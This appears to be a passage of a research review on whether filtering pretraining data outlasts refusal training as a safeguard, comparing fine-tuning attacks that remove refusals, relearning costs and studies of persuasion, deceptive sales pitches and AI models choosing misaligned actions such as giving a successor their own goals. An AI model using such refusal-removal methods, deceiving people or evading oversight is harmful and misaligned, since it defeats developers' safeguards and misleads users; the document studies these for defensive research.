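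Beam's protection against misuse therefore depends mainly on refusals. Reflection repeatedly trained a model, searched for prompts that made it misbehave, and added the successful ones to the training data. In the company's own evaluation, Beam refused or steered away from 88.9 percent of harmful requests and helped with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. Refusal training can also make a model less helpful with harmless requests. In one stage of training, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3 percent in relative terms while help with harmless ones fell by 10.5 percent, though a later stage reversed much of this.

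The knowledge behind those refusals is considerable. On a test of practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, Beam got 61 percent of the questions right, the highest score among 13 open models. The test's creators consider anything above 31 percent better than the typical expert. Beam's refusals also have gaps. In another test, models had to alter DNA sequences so that the safety screening of DNA orders would miss them. Beam scored poorly, averaging 27.9 percent, but none of its responses counted as a refusal.

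### Open weights and hosted services

Which safeguard is better depends on how an attacker can reach the model. Users of a hosted service normally reach it only through prompts, and OpenAI reports progress in defending against attacks by that route. The provider can also run classifiers on inputs and outputs, watch for repeated attempts, and train the next version against known jailbreaks, so refusals don't have to be perfect. Removing a whole field of knowledge, however, would affect every doctor and researcher who uses the service, unless the provider gave trusted users another way to access it.

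Ignorance still has some value for a hosted model as a last layer behind other safeguards. It would also matter if someone stole the weights. OpenAI takes that risk seriously enough to encrypt Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of the model. O'Brien and colleagues add that resistance to tampering is good evidence that a model lacks an ability. A long record of refusals is weaker evidence, because it shows only that nobody has yet found a prompt that gets past them.

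When a model's weights are open, attackers can use every method of attack, without the developer's classifiers or monitoring to stop them. Zhao and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning removes trained refusals. Of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested, only filtering the training data withstood both hostile and harmless fine-tuning. The argument for ignorance is therefore strongest for open-weight models, at least for precise facts.

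One ignorant model protects nobody if an attacker can download a knowledgeable one instead. On the pathogen test, all 13 open models scored well above the 31 percent mark. Reflection judged Beam's contribution to the risk of biological weapons to be "Limited" because the model doesn't materially add to what comparable open models already make possible. This is a reasonable way to assess a single release, but if every developer reasons like this, none has much incentive to filter, and filtering would only stop an attacker if the developers of all comparable models did it. Models already released will also remain available, although their other advantages over newer ignorant models would shrink as the technology improves.

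### What search tools do to ignorance

An assistant with a search tool can look up information missing from its weights, so the user doesn't have to find it. Keeping a subject out of the weights may therefore delay the assistant by only a few seconds.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little danger if a search engine readily turns up the harmful information, because a person could find it without the model. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a project that requires finding, understanding and combining dozens of technical papers, because a capable model could do that work for a person who lacks the training.

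Models can also take in far more text at once than before. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were limited to 2,048 tokens, enough for an abstract and a question, while Beam can take in a million. The papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning averaged about 6,000 tokens, so roughly 160 of them would fit into one Beam prompt.

It isn't known whether an ignorant model could make good use of 160 papers. The questions about abstracts were an easy test, since each prompt contained the right passage and nothing misleading or contradictory. Real searches return outdated methods, failed experiments and papers with conflicting results, and choosing between them takes some of the background knowledge that a filter removes. Even with the right abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one, perhaps because the best answers combine the prompt with what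 the model learned in training. The disadvantage might be much larger in a long project, or a model with strong general reasoning might infer the missing knowledge from textbooks that no filter would remove.

The provider of a hosted service can at least control what its search tool returns, for example by having a classifier check each page before the model sees it. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can connect it to any search engine, or to a folder of papers they have collected.

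## Why is toxicity cheap to relearn and expertise costly?

Filtering out toxic text sometimes left small models harder to steer and easier to jailbreak, but filtering out specialist biology text produced models that resisted a long fine-tuning attack. O'Brien and colleagues proposed that these results conflict because the two groups of researchers had removed different kinds of content.

Earlier studies of toxic text suggested that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behavior to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies only to propensities, such as toxicity or attempted compliance with harmful requests. For precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training text, they expect filtering to be a lasting safeguard. They call this speculation but cite one other paper in support, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), which reached similar conclusions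 about filtered knowledge with models of up to 500 million weights.

The proposal makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that training on harmful text helps a model behave well, but only where the harm is a way of behaving. The second is that filtering out harmful text has a lasting effect, but only where the harm depends on facts. A model never trained on abusive text might turn abusive after fifty examples, yet still be just as easy to train to be polite as a model trained on plenty of it. The 4chan experiment is evidence about the first claim, and fine-tuning attacks are evidence about the second. Most of this section is about fine-tuning attacks.

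### Attacking a model that never read toxic text

O'Brien and colleagues tested their idea on two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from Safety Pretraining, a 2025 project by Maini and others. One had ordinary pretraining, and the other was pretrained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. They also tried, without much success, to defend these models with deliberately wrong answers.

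The researchers fine-tuned both models on 3,900 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, making five passes through the set (1,218 steps). They also tried prompts with solved examples, the automated prompt search GCG, and changes to the models' activations. Then they gave each model 250 new harmful requests and used another language model to grade the answers.

The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the ordinary one, and this advantage wasn't consistent across the versions tested. It was substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing solved examples. Both models resisted GCG and changes to their activations fairly well. Circuit breaking was an effective defense here, although fine-tuning had quickly undone it in the biology experiments.

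This fits the hypothesis, but it is fairly weak evidence. The attack had a single fixed length, so the result doesn't show how quickly it worked on each model. If it succeeded on the ordinary model after 50 examples and on the filtered one after 2,000, the final result would show only that it succeeded on both. The grader also scored how correct and specific each answer was, so the result doesn't separate a model's willingness to help from its knowledge of how to. O'Brien and colleagues also warn against assuming that results from such small models extend to large ones.

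### Measuring the cost of relearning

A better test would count how much training an attacker needs. Let *M* be the model with the safeguard and *M*₀ a model trained in the same way without it. Let *S* be the score on whatever the safeguard should prevent, with higher scores meaning more of it. The relearning cost *R* is then:

*R* = the smallest *n* for which *S*(*M* after *n* tokens of fine-tuning) ≥ *S*(*M*₀)

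The term "relearning" is a little loose, since a filtered model may be learning the subject for the first time. The definition sets the same endpoint for first-time learning and relearning.

In a hypothetical test of 100 four-option questions about card fraud, an unfiltered model answers 60 correctly. Model A was trained on the same text but has learned to refuse such questions, so it scores 0. Model B was never trained on text about card fraud and doesn't refuse anything, so it guesses and scores about 25. Based on these scores, A is the safer model.

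An attacker now fine-tunes both on 100 examples of an assistant complying with whatever the user asks. At 200 tokens each, that makes 20,000 tokens. Model A stops refusing and scores 60 again, so its relearning cost is at most 20,000 tokens. The examples needn't have mentioned card fraud at all. Model B still scores 25, because nobody has told it anything about the subject. Suppose the unfiltered model's lead comes from 5,000 separate facts, and B needs to read 20 passages of 200 tokens to pick up each one. Its relearning cost would be:

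5,000 × 20 × 200 = 20 million tokens

These numbers are invented, and real passages usually teach several facts at once. But the example shows how the measure can distinguish knowledge the weights already hold from knowledge they lack. An attacker needs roughly the same small amount of training to bring out existing knowledge, however much there is, but needs more training to supply missing knowledge as the number of things to teach grows.

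Roger's test for whether unlearning has removed information relies on the same difference.

How hard relearning appears also depends on the attack, because a weak attack makes any safeguard look harder to undo than it is. *R* is the minimum over every possible attack, but researchers can only report the lowest value among the attacks they tried. Rathi and Radford therefore chose, for each model, the learning rate that reached the target soonest.

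### Why a manner is cheaper than a subject

In the example, A had been trained to refuse but kept the underlying knowledge. That doesn't yet explain the Safety Pretraining result, where the filtered model had read much less harmful text, yet its safe behavior broke down about as easily as the ordinary model's.

Toxicity is probably easier to relearn than expertise because it is a style, and a style stays much the same across topics. Someone who has seen a few insulting replies to gardening questions can work out what an insulting reply to a tax question would look like. Filtering toxic text out of a language model's training data still leaves text about quarrels, disappointment and contempt, along with the ordinary words that insults use. The model mostly has to learn to combine those words into insults more often. Virology doesn't generalize this way, because knowing how one virus spreads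 is little help in working out which mutation matters in another.

Emergent misalignment provides some evidence for this. Betley, Evans and others introduced the term in a 2025 paper, cited by Rathi and Radford, which reported that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it misaligned far outside that task. Evans's seafood experiment is a clear case, because recipes can't contain the information needed for bad behavior on subjects other than cooking, so that information must have come from the model itself. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which Rathi and Radford also cite, attributes the effect to features inside the model that represent a persona, which would explain why fine-tuning in one area changes behavior in so many others.

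However, the models in this kind of experiment have presumably read about many badly behaved people and machines during pretraining. Emergent misalignment therefore shows how little it takes to bring out a disposition whose ingredients a model has already learned. It is weaker evidence about models trained without those ingredients, and the Safety Pretraining models are closer to that case.

### How many examples it takes

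Zhao and colleagues needed at most 400 examples of compliance to remove trained refusals.

Expertise that a developer has only suppressed comes back about as easily as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues compared their attacks with those in ten earlier studies, all of which tried to get dual-use biology out of a model by fine-tuning it. Four of the studies used no more than 128 different training examples, and one used two. These figures describe the attacks as run, and some were longer than necessary. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the best earlier safeguards held out against only dozens or hundreds of examples.

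So expertise isn't costly to recover just because it is expertise. There are really four cases:

| | Style-like behavior | Capability-like knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard added after pretraining | Up to 400 examples removed refusals (Zhao and colleagues) | Earlier methods withstood dozens or hundreds of examples (survey by O'Brien and colleagues) |
| Text filtered out before pretraining | Little added resistance to 3,900 examples (O'Brien and colleagues) | Knowledge still below the unfiltered model's after 305 million tokens (O'Brien and colleagues) |

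Relearning looks difficult only in the last case, which is also the only one where the attacker has to teach the model many separate things.

This particular attack would have needed more than 305 million tokens, because the filtered models had not fully relearned the material by that point. Still, 305 million is only about 0.06 percent of the 550 billion tokens used to train the models.

Token counts also leave out the money and effort needed to obtain the text. Anyone can write a hundred rude replies in an afternoon, or have another model write them. Specialist text can be expensive. The WMDP datasets and tests cost $200,000, though that probably overstates the price of such text. The gap between relearning toxicity and relearning expertise is probably wider in money and effort than in tokens, at least where the useful text isn't public.

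A developer can restore removed knowledge much more easily than an attacker can, because the developer already has the removed text. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, and that starting it 40 percent of the way through made it about ten times less effective. They therefore suggest that a developer could filter first and later teach the missing subject to a copy for trusted users, which would be fairly cheap compared with training a second model from scratch. Doing the same would be quite expensive for an outsider.

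### When filtering barely beats unlearning

Rathi and Radford measured how much training their medical models needed to relearn the filtered content, and the results are less clear-cut than those in the table above. They fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model did.

For comparison, they applied an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) to an unfiltered model. RMU trains a model so that its activations for the unwanted subject point in a random direction, while its activations for other text stay as they were. It has roughly the same effect as circuit breaking but achieves it differently.

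At 1.8 billion weights, the unlearned model was the cheapest to restore, as expected. The other models needed more fine-tuning tokens by these factors:

- document filtering: 1.5 times as many
- loss masking: 3 times as many
- token removal: 13 times as many

Token removal did well. But document filtering was barely better than unlearning, even though *Deep Ignorance* had found filtering more than ten times as resistant as the post-training safeguards it was compared with.

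The second half of the hypothesis may explain this. It applies to knowledge that comes from a *small subset* of documents, but medical words are scattered across most pages in Rathi and Radford's corpus, and many survive document filtering. Specialist virology terms are much rarer outside specialist papers. If so, document filtering left the models with some medical knowledge, so they had less to relearn.

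That can't be the whole story, because relearning cost doesn't follow ignorance very closely. Rathi and Radford's most striking number is a 7,000-fold effect for token removal, and it is tempting to read it as the attacker's burden. It measures something else. They trained unfiltered models of several sizes and recorded how medical loss fell as training compute *C* increased, which follows a power law, *L* ∝ *C*^(−α). For each filtered model, they read off the compute *C*ᵇ at which an unfiltered model would have had the same medical loss:

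slowdown = *C* / *C*ᵇ

The slowdown measures how much the model missed during pretraining, but an attacker can restore the missing knowledge without repeating pretraining. The filtered model already knows English, chemistry and a fair amount of biology, and the attacker can train it only on medical text.

Token removal was more than 200 times as effective as document filtering when measured by slowdown (7,000 compared with about 30), but only about 9 times as effective when measured by resistance to relearning (13 compared with 1.5).

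The unlearned model is an even clearer case. Before the attack, its medical loss was much higher than any filtered model's, so it appeared to have the least medical knowledge, but its loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began. A developer who tested the models only before the attack would have picked unlearning, which was the weakest safeguard.

As the models grew, restoring the missing capability took a smaller fraction of their pretraining compute, whichever method had been used. Unlearning weakened fastest, so filtering's relative advantage increased with model size even though filtering weakened too.

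### Training against the unwanted text

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a use for the documents that filtering removes. They filtered the medical documents out of FineWeb-Edu, removing 20 percent of the tokens, and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they inserted one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text. Gradient ascent reverses normal training by changing the weights to make the model's predictions worse. The extra steps added about 2 percent to the computation.

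Glarou and Jaggi then measured relearning cost much as Rathi and Radford had, by fine-tuning on PubMed until the model matched an unfiltered one. In their comparison, they applied RMU to a model that they had already filtered, so it was an addition to filtering and not an alternative. These are the results in millions of tokens:

| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
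|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER needed over 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone. General text prediction hardly worsened, and the model lost somewhat more biology knowledge than with document filtering, but less than with token filtering.

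A side experiment by Glarou and Jaggi matters for evaluating safeguards because it did far more damage to a model's medical knowledge but made that knowledge practically no harder to relearn. An optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, keeps a running record of recent adjustments. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate records for the normal and the reversed steps. When they used a single shared record instead, their smallest model's loss on PubMed text rose by 10.99, compared with 0.47 for separate records, and its performance on biology was also ruined. Relearning medicine took 1.62 times as much effort as it did after filtering, compared with 1.66 times for separate records. Nearly all the extra damage disappeared in the first few steps of the attack.

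DETER also makes it harder to attribute the difficulty of relearning to the subject itself. Medicine was the subject in every column of the table, yet the effort needed to relearn it varied by a factor of 20 depending on what the developer did. It is also debatable whether a DETER model is ignorant in the sense meant by the case for ignorance, since it did train on medical documents, only backward. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether such a model has less knowledge or merely organizes it in a way that slows fine-tuning.

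IF-Guide also trained models against unwanted text, and it left behind a direction that an attacker could reverse. A DETER model might have a similar weak point. Glarou and Jaggi attacked their models by fine-tuning and acknowledge that they didn't test other kinds of tampering exhaustively.

The advantage also depends on the test. On medical questions rather than PubMed text, the DETER models at the two largest sizes were still worse than the document-filtered models at the end of the longest attacks, but no longer worse than the token-filtered ones.

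### A hundred thousand tokens or hundreds of millions

Glarou and Jaggi point out that the token budgets in that table are small in absolute terms. After document filtering, the billion-weight model caught up with the unfiltered one after about 100,000 tokens, or about 16 papers of average length from the biology collection that O'Brien and colleagues used. Even DETER's 2.09 million tokens come to about 335 papers, or 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining tokens.

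On this evidence, expertise doesn't seem to take much data to relearn. If Zhao and colleagues' examples of compliance averaged 250 tokens, 400 of them would come to 100,000 tokens, so undoing a refusal would take as many tokens as undoing the removal of medicine.

The number of tokens needed for relearning also stayed nearly flat as the models grew. Glarou and Jaggi used about 20 tokens of pretraining text per weight, so their largest model was trained on nine times as much text as their smallest. After document filtering, relearning took 0.13 million tokens for the smallest model and 0.10 million for the largest. As a share of pretraining, this is a more than tenfold drop, which agrees with the trend Rathi and Radford found.

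In one experiment 100,000 tokens were enough, while in another 305 million weren't. The smaller number is only about 16 papers, too few to learn medicine from. The most likely explanation is the score the attacked model had to match. Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, measured how well a model predicts the next token of a PubMed article. Much of that depends on style, such as the passive sentences, the order of the sections, and the way a paper reports its sample size and hedges its conclusions. The unfiltered model had been trained on educational web pages, with no extra training on PubMed, while the attacked model was being trained only on PubMed. The attacked model could probably have matched the unfiltered model's score by learning the style of such papers, well before it had learned much of their content.

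O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about particular viruses and laboratory techniques, which familiarity with scientific prose does little to help answer. Their models were also almost seven times as large as Glarou and Jaggi's largest and were trained on over 25 times as much text, so the unfiltered model may have known more and been harder to match. The subject they removed was narrower, too. But the choice of test seems the most likely reason for a gap this large, and it means that "hundreds of millions of tokens" and "a few hundred examples" don't measure the same thing.

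### Toxicity and expertise on one scale

The evidence that toxicity is easier to relearn than expertise therefore comes from separate studies, which used different models, attacks and criteria for success. In their own comparison, O'Brien and colleagues compared 1.7-billion-parameter chat models, whose answers were graded for harmfulness, with 6.9-billion-parameter models that had never been trained to chat and took a multiple-choice test.

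A fairer experiment would remove equal amounts of two kinds of text, such as abusive posts and virology papers, from one corpus. The researchers would train a model on the rest, fine-tune it on each kind of text in turn, and count the tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model. They would need two criteria for a match in each subject, one for how the model writes and one for what it says.

The hypothesis predicts that, in such an experiment, the model would catch up on an automated toxicity score after very few abusive posts. It should need many more to predict the next word on /pol/, or to explain the slang, running jokes and coded references there. Those tasks depend on precise, separate facts that appear in few other places, and the model would have to learn them one by one. Similarly, it should need only a few papers to sound like a virologist, but thousands to answer a virologist's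 questions.

If that is right, distinguishing between the parts of each subject is more useful than distinguishing toxicity from virology. Both have a part that is easy to relearn and a part that is hard to relearn, and what a developer gains from filtering depends on which part an attacker needs. A harasser can do plenty of damage with a model that has relearned only the style of abuse, while someone trying to make a virus more transmissible gets nothing from a model that has only learned to write like a journal.

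## Which harms fall between style and expertise?

Many harms are harder to classify than insults or facts about viruses. Fraudsters, abusive partners and hackers all need some knowledge, but much of it is widely known, and the people trying to stop them need it too. To judge whether filtering would help here, a developer has to know what the filter would remove, what a model could infer from the remaining harmless text, and what protection users would lose.

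### Manipulation and fraud

A filter for manipulative text would remove scam messages, propaganda and high-pressure sales scripts. It would make a model less persuasive only if models learn persuasion mainly from such text. No one appears to have tested this by training matched models with and without such text, so the evidence is indirect.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change participants' minds about British policy in text chats. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The models still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters.

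The models' advantage seems to come from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 percent. Emotional technique seems to have mattered less, since people who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

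*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which covers 17 models and 76,977 participants, reports that persuasion increased with the density of information. The most persuasive models and prompts tended to be the least accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to argue with information, so the experiments don't show what manipulative tactics would have added. But a model that can produce relevant claims quickly is already very persuasive, and it can learn to do this from encyclopedias and newspapers.

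That combination suits a fraudster, who doesn't care whether the claims are true. Participants in the 2026 experiments were nearly as likely to feel deceived by an accurate partner as by an inaccurate one. In another of those experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation months later, but a scammer needs the victim's trust only until the payment goes through.

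Training can also make a model more deceptive without a dataset of deceptive text to imitate. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches from ordinary product descriptions, campaign messages from biographies of political candidates, and social media posts from news articles, with instructions to stay truthful. A third model played an audience that chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained the first two models on the winners. The share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent with one training method, and disinformation in its posts rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent with another. Harmful behavior increased in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which became less common.

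These rates are low, and both models' pretraining data presumably included plenty of advertising. The experiment therefore can't show that a model with no knowledge of manipulation would have developed it. But it does suggest that clean source material offers little protection if the training rewards whatever an audience prefers.

A model's tendency to manipulate also seems to vary with the task. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ranked six frontier models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings, including negotiations and office-style workflows. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. In some settings, manipulation depended mostly on incentives and on whether the instructions demanded honesty; in others, it depended on the task's difficulty. A filter that made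 a model more honest in negotiations might therefore not make it more honest in sales pitches.

It might also change how often a model manipulates without changing how well it does so. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures these separately, the first by the model's behavior and the second by its effect on people.

A filter would remove examples of the parcel scam that a model could easily replace, using real courier notices for the format and any text about deadlines for the urgency. The filter would most likely hurt the customer who forwards the message and asks whether it is real. Turning stolen card numbers into money, however, depends on current details of payment systems that few documents contain. Bank investigators need those details too, but there are few enough investigators that a provider could give them separate access.

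### Grooming and coercive control

Coercive control is a pattern of abuse in which someone gradually takes over a partner's life, for instance by restricting their friendships, money and privacy. Like grooming, it consists largely of acts that can be innocent on their own, such as giving presents or asking where a partner is.

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her boyfriend wants to see her location at all times because he worries about her, and that he has taken over her bank account to save her the trouble. An assistant trained on survivors' accounts, court reports and advice from domestic violence charities can point out that his behavior fits a pattern of coercive control, while one without that training might call him thoughtful.

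A filter that removed every description of these patterns would probably hurt victims more than abusers. Abusers often behave this way without instruction, and a model could mainly add patience and fluent writing, which no filter would remove. But victims may not know the pattern has a name, and parents and teachers have the same problem with grooming.

Removing records of actual abuse while keeping the guidance written to prevent it would also protect the victims' privacy. It is uncertain how well a model could then recognize an abusive conversation in progress, since real conversations are less obvious than the examples in a guide. Sabadin and colleagues found no public test that would measure this.

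### Attacks on software

Suppose a program stores a user's name without checking its length. A name that is too long may overwrite other data in the computer's memory, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control. To fix the program by adding a length check, a model must be able to notice that the check is missing, which is also how an attacker finds the flaw.

The closest evidence on whether a filter could separate the two skills comes from medicine and biology. Rathi and Radford filtered out between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens and compared how much worse the models became at each subject. For the same decline in medicine, filtering single tokens harmed biology less than filtering whole documents. A more precise filter can therefore better separate neighboring fields.

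Attack and defense in software are probably much harder to separate than medicine and biology. Medicine has its own vocabulary, whereas the same ten lines of code might belong to an attack, a textbook exercise or a bug report that shows the developer how to reproduce the problem. A filter could remove finished attack tools and instructions for avoiding detection, but it could hardly remove software updates, and anyone who compares a program before and after a security update can see roughly where the flaw was.

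A model can also rebuild this knowledge by experiment. If it has access to a computer, it can run a program thousands of times, see what makes the program crash and try again. It can often find out within seconds that an idea about a program is wrong, whereas finding such an error about a biological virus may take weeks in a laboratory. A model that is skilled at programming could learn a good deal this way even if it had read nothing about attacks.

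Some knowledge about attacks, such as knowledge of an undisclosed flaw in a particular water pump's controller, resembles specialist virology. Few documents describe the flaw, and a model can't deduce it without the controller's code. Filtering could keep such facts out of the model's weights, though they stop being useful once the manufacturer fixes the flaw. The general ability to find flaws stays useful for longer, and programmers need it to write secure software.

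### Unsafe images from safe ones

Researchers have used image generators to test directly whether a model can rebuild what a filter removed. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a generator with 1.2 billion weights several times on roughly 8 million captioned images, varying the share of unsafe ones. A safety classifier identified the unsafe images, using nine categories that included violence, nudity, weapons and hate. Each model then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts likely to produce unsafe ones. Afterward, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about 3,100 attractive images that four classifiers had all labeled safe, and tested it again.

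| Unsafe images in training | Unsafe output | Unsafe output after fine-tuning on safe images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Filtering helped, but the model trained on no unsafe images still produced many. False alarms don't seem to explain this, because the classifier flagged only about 1 percent of any model's images on the 1,000 harmless prompts.

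The filter might also have missed some unsafe images. To check, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model only on images that all four classifiers considered safe, and its rate was still 13.6 percent. When they trained on real images from the web instead of machine-made ones, the rate rose to 23.1 percent. They concluded that the generator was probably combining safe parts into unsafe images. For example, a model that can draw a person lying on the ground and a puddle of red paint can already draw most of the elements of a violent death.

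The researchers reached that explanation by ruling out others, but they didn't fully rule out the text encoder, the part of the system that converts a prompt into numbers. The encoder came from an existing language model, which had presumably been trained on text about violence and nudity, and the researchers did not retrain it on filtered text. Replacing it with an encoder trained to forget unsafe concepts lowered the rate to 9.6 percent. Removing a single "unsafe" direction from the original encoder's output made no difference, but the encoder could represent the same concepts in other ways. The system as a whole therefore had more information about unsafe concepts than its training images suggest.

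Models' ability to produce unsafe images without training on them also varied by category. The model trained on no unsafe images produced nudity about half as often as the model trained on the most, but it produced images in the weapons and drugs category about four fifths as often. Presumably a model can learn the shape of a knife from pictures of kitchens, but has fewer harmless images from which to learn explicit nudity. How often models produced hateful or self-harm images had no clear relationship to the share of unsafe training data. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that these categories depend more on context than on knowing what a particular thing looks like.

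*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering out a harmless component offered limited protection and also damaged harmless abilities.

Fine-tuning on a few thousand safe images raised the cleanest model's rate by 8.7 points, more than any other model's in the table. The researchers suspect that the new images simply made the generator better at drawing, and so made its combinations more realistic. The model trained without unsafe images was still the safest of the four after fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects can't supply a missing fact about virology.

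### Working out a withheld fact

Language models can also combine harmless pieces of information. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". No example named the place, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers away. The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its food. In other tasks, models worked out from individual tosses whether a coin was biased, or described a mathematical function after training on pairs of inputs and outputs.

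The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but both are now old. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) continues this line of research, reporting that models can use facts from earlier training to explain examples of behavior they encounter later.

These experiments made the inference easier than it would be in an ordinary corpus. GPT-3.5 was trained on about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, all consistent with one answer. Hints about a dangerous fact would be rarer, mixed with errors and spread across unrelated documents.

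Filtering should also work better against surprising experimental results than against conclusions that a good student could reach from a textbook. Some facts follow logically from others, as a city's location on a map follows from three accurate distances. But biology textbooks may only narrow down the possible results of an experiment they don't describe. A better model will narrow them further, but someone still has to find out which one is right.

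### Text about misbehaving AI

The web has many stories about machines that deceive people or resist being switched off, and research papers on whether real systems might do so. If models imitate what they read about AI, this text could make them behave worse. Such behavior would be a propensity, so O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis would predict little lasting benefit from filtering out the text.

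*Alignment Pretraining* tested this with four models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data from which a word-based filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, that showed AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

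The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it situations with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or its own. For 2,671 questions, the invented documents had covered similar situations. Another 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, had no matching documents. The percentages show how often each model chose the bad action before post-training:

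| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behavior added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time. On the matching questions, the models trained on ordinary text and on added stories of bad behavior were close to that rate, so their scores may partly reflect random choice. The added stories also had no effect on the questions without matching documents. The evidence that such text makes models misbehave is therefore modest and comes mainly from the improvement after filtering. The evidence that good examples help is much stronger.

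The model trained with AI discussion filtered out did worse than the model trained with added examples of good AI behavior. Those examples often described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it, so they were partly text about harm. The filtered model had read very little about how an AI might behave in such a situation.

After all four models received the same post-training, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34 percent of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on good examples. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories of bad behavior now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that the stories may have made bad behavior easier to target in post-training, as Li and colleagues had argued about toxic text. However, each model came from a single training run, and a choice between two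 written options reveals little about how a model would act with real tools over several hours.

The result gives the hypothesis mixed support. Pretraining data clearly affected a propensity, and filtering alone reduced it, so filtering is useful for more than limiting what models know. But the extra good examples did not stop fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task from causing emergent misalignment. Pretraining seems to have changed the models' default behavior without making it much harder to change again.

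This body of text also contains some precise facts. The researchers note that detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model infer when someone is watching. A developer could keep the stories and remove those details, but the model would need them to help people with safety research.

### What decides a case

Whether filtering gives lasting protection seems to depend on how precise the necessary knowledge is, how rare its sources are, and whether a model can rebuild it from harmless parts. Filtering does more harm the more defenders need the same knowledge. The entries below apply these features to the cases above, with virology for comparison. They are rough judgments, since nobody has measured all of these cases in the same way.

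| Case | Needs precise facts | Sources are rare | Model could rebuild it | Who needs it for protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a scam message | No | No | Easily | Anyone who gets one |
| Cashing in stolen cards | Yes | Fairly | In part | Mostly bank investigators |
| Grooming and coercive control | Few | No | Largely | Victims, parents, teachers |
| Finding common software flaws | Some | No | Yes, partly by experiment | Most programmers |
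| Drawing explicit nudity | Visual detail | Fairly | In part | Mostly image moderators |
| An AI's habit of deceiving people | Few | No | Probably | Safety researchers |
| Making a virus more transmissible | Yes | Yes | Probably only in part | A small number of specialists |

The features can favor different decisions about filtering. A precise fact may appear on thousands of pages, and a filter will probably miss some of them. If a fact is rare but easy to deduce, catching every copy won't help much. Even a filter that works perfectly may be a bad idea if the people who lose the knowledge are mostly those at risk. Grooming is the clearest example, because warnings about it have to reach people who don't yet know they need them.

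Of the four features, a model's ability to rebuild filtered knowledge is the most likely to change as models improve. Better reasoning lets a model draw more conclusions from the same harmless text, and access to a computer lets it test its guesses. Later models may also need fewer documents to learn about a rare experiment, even though the number available stays the same. A developer who has filtered a subject out of one model would have to check again whether the next one can work it out.

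## Can harmful material be taught without teaching the harm?

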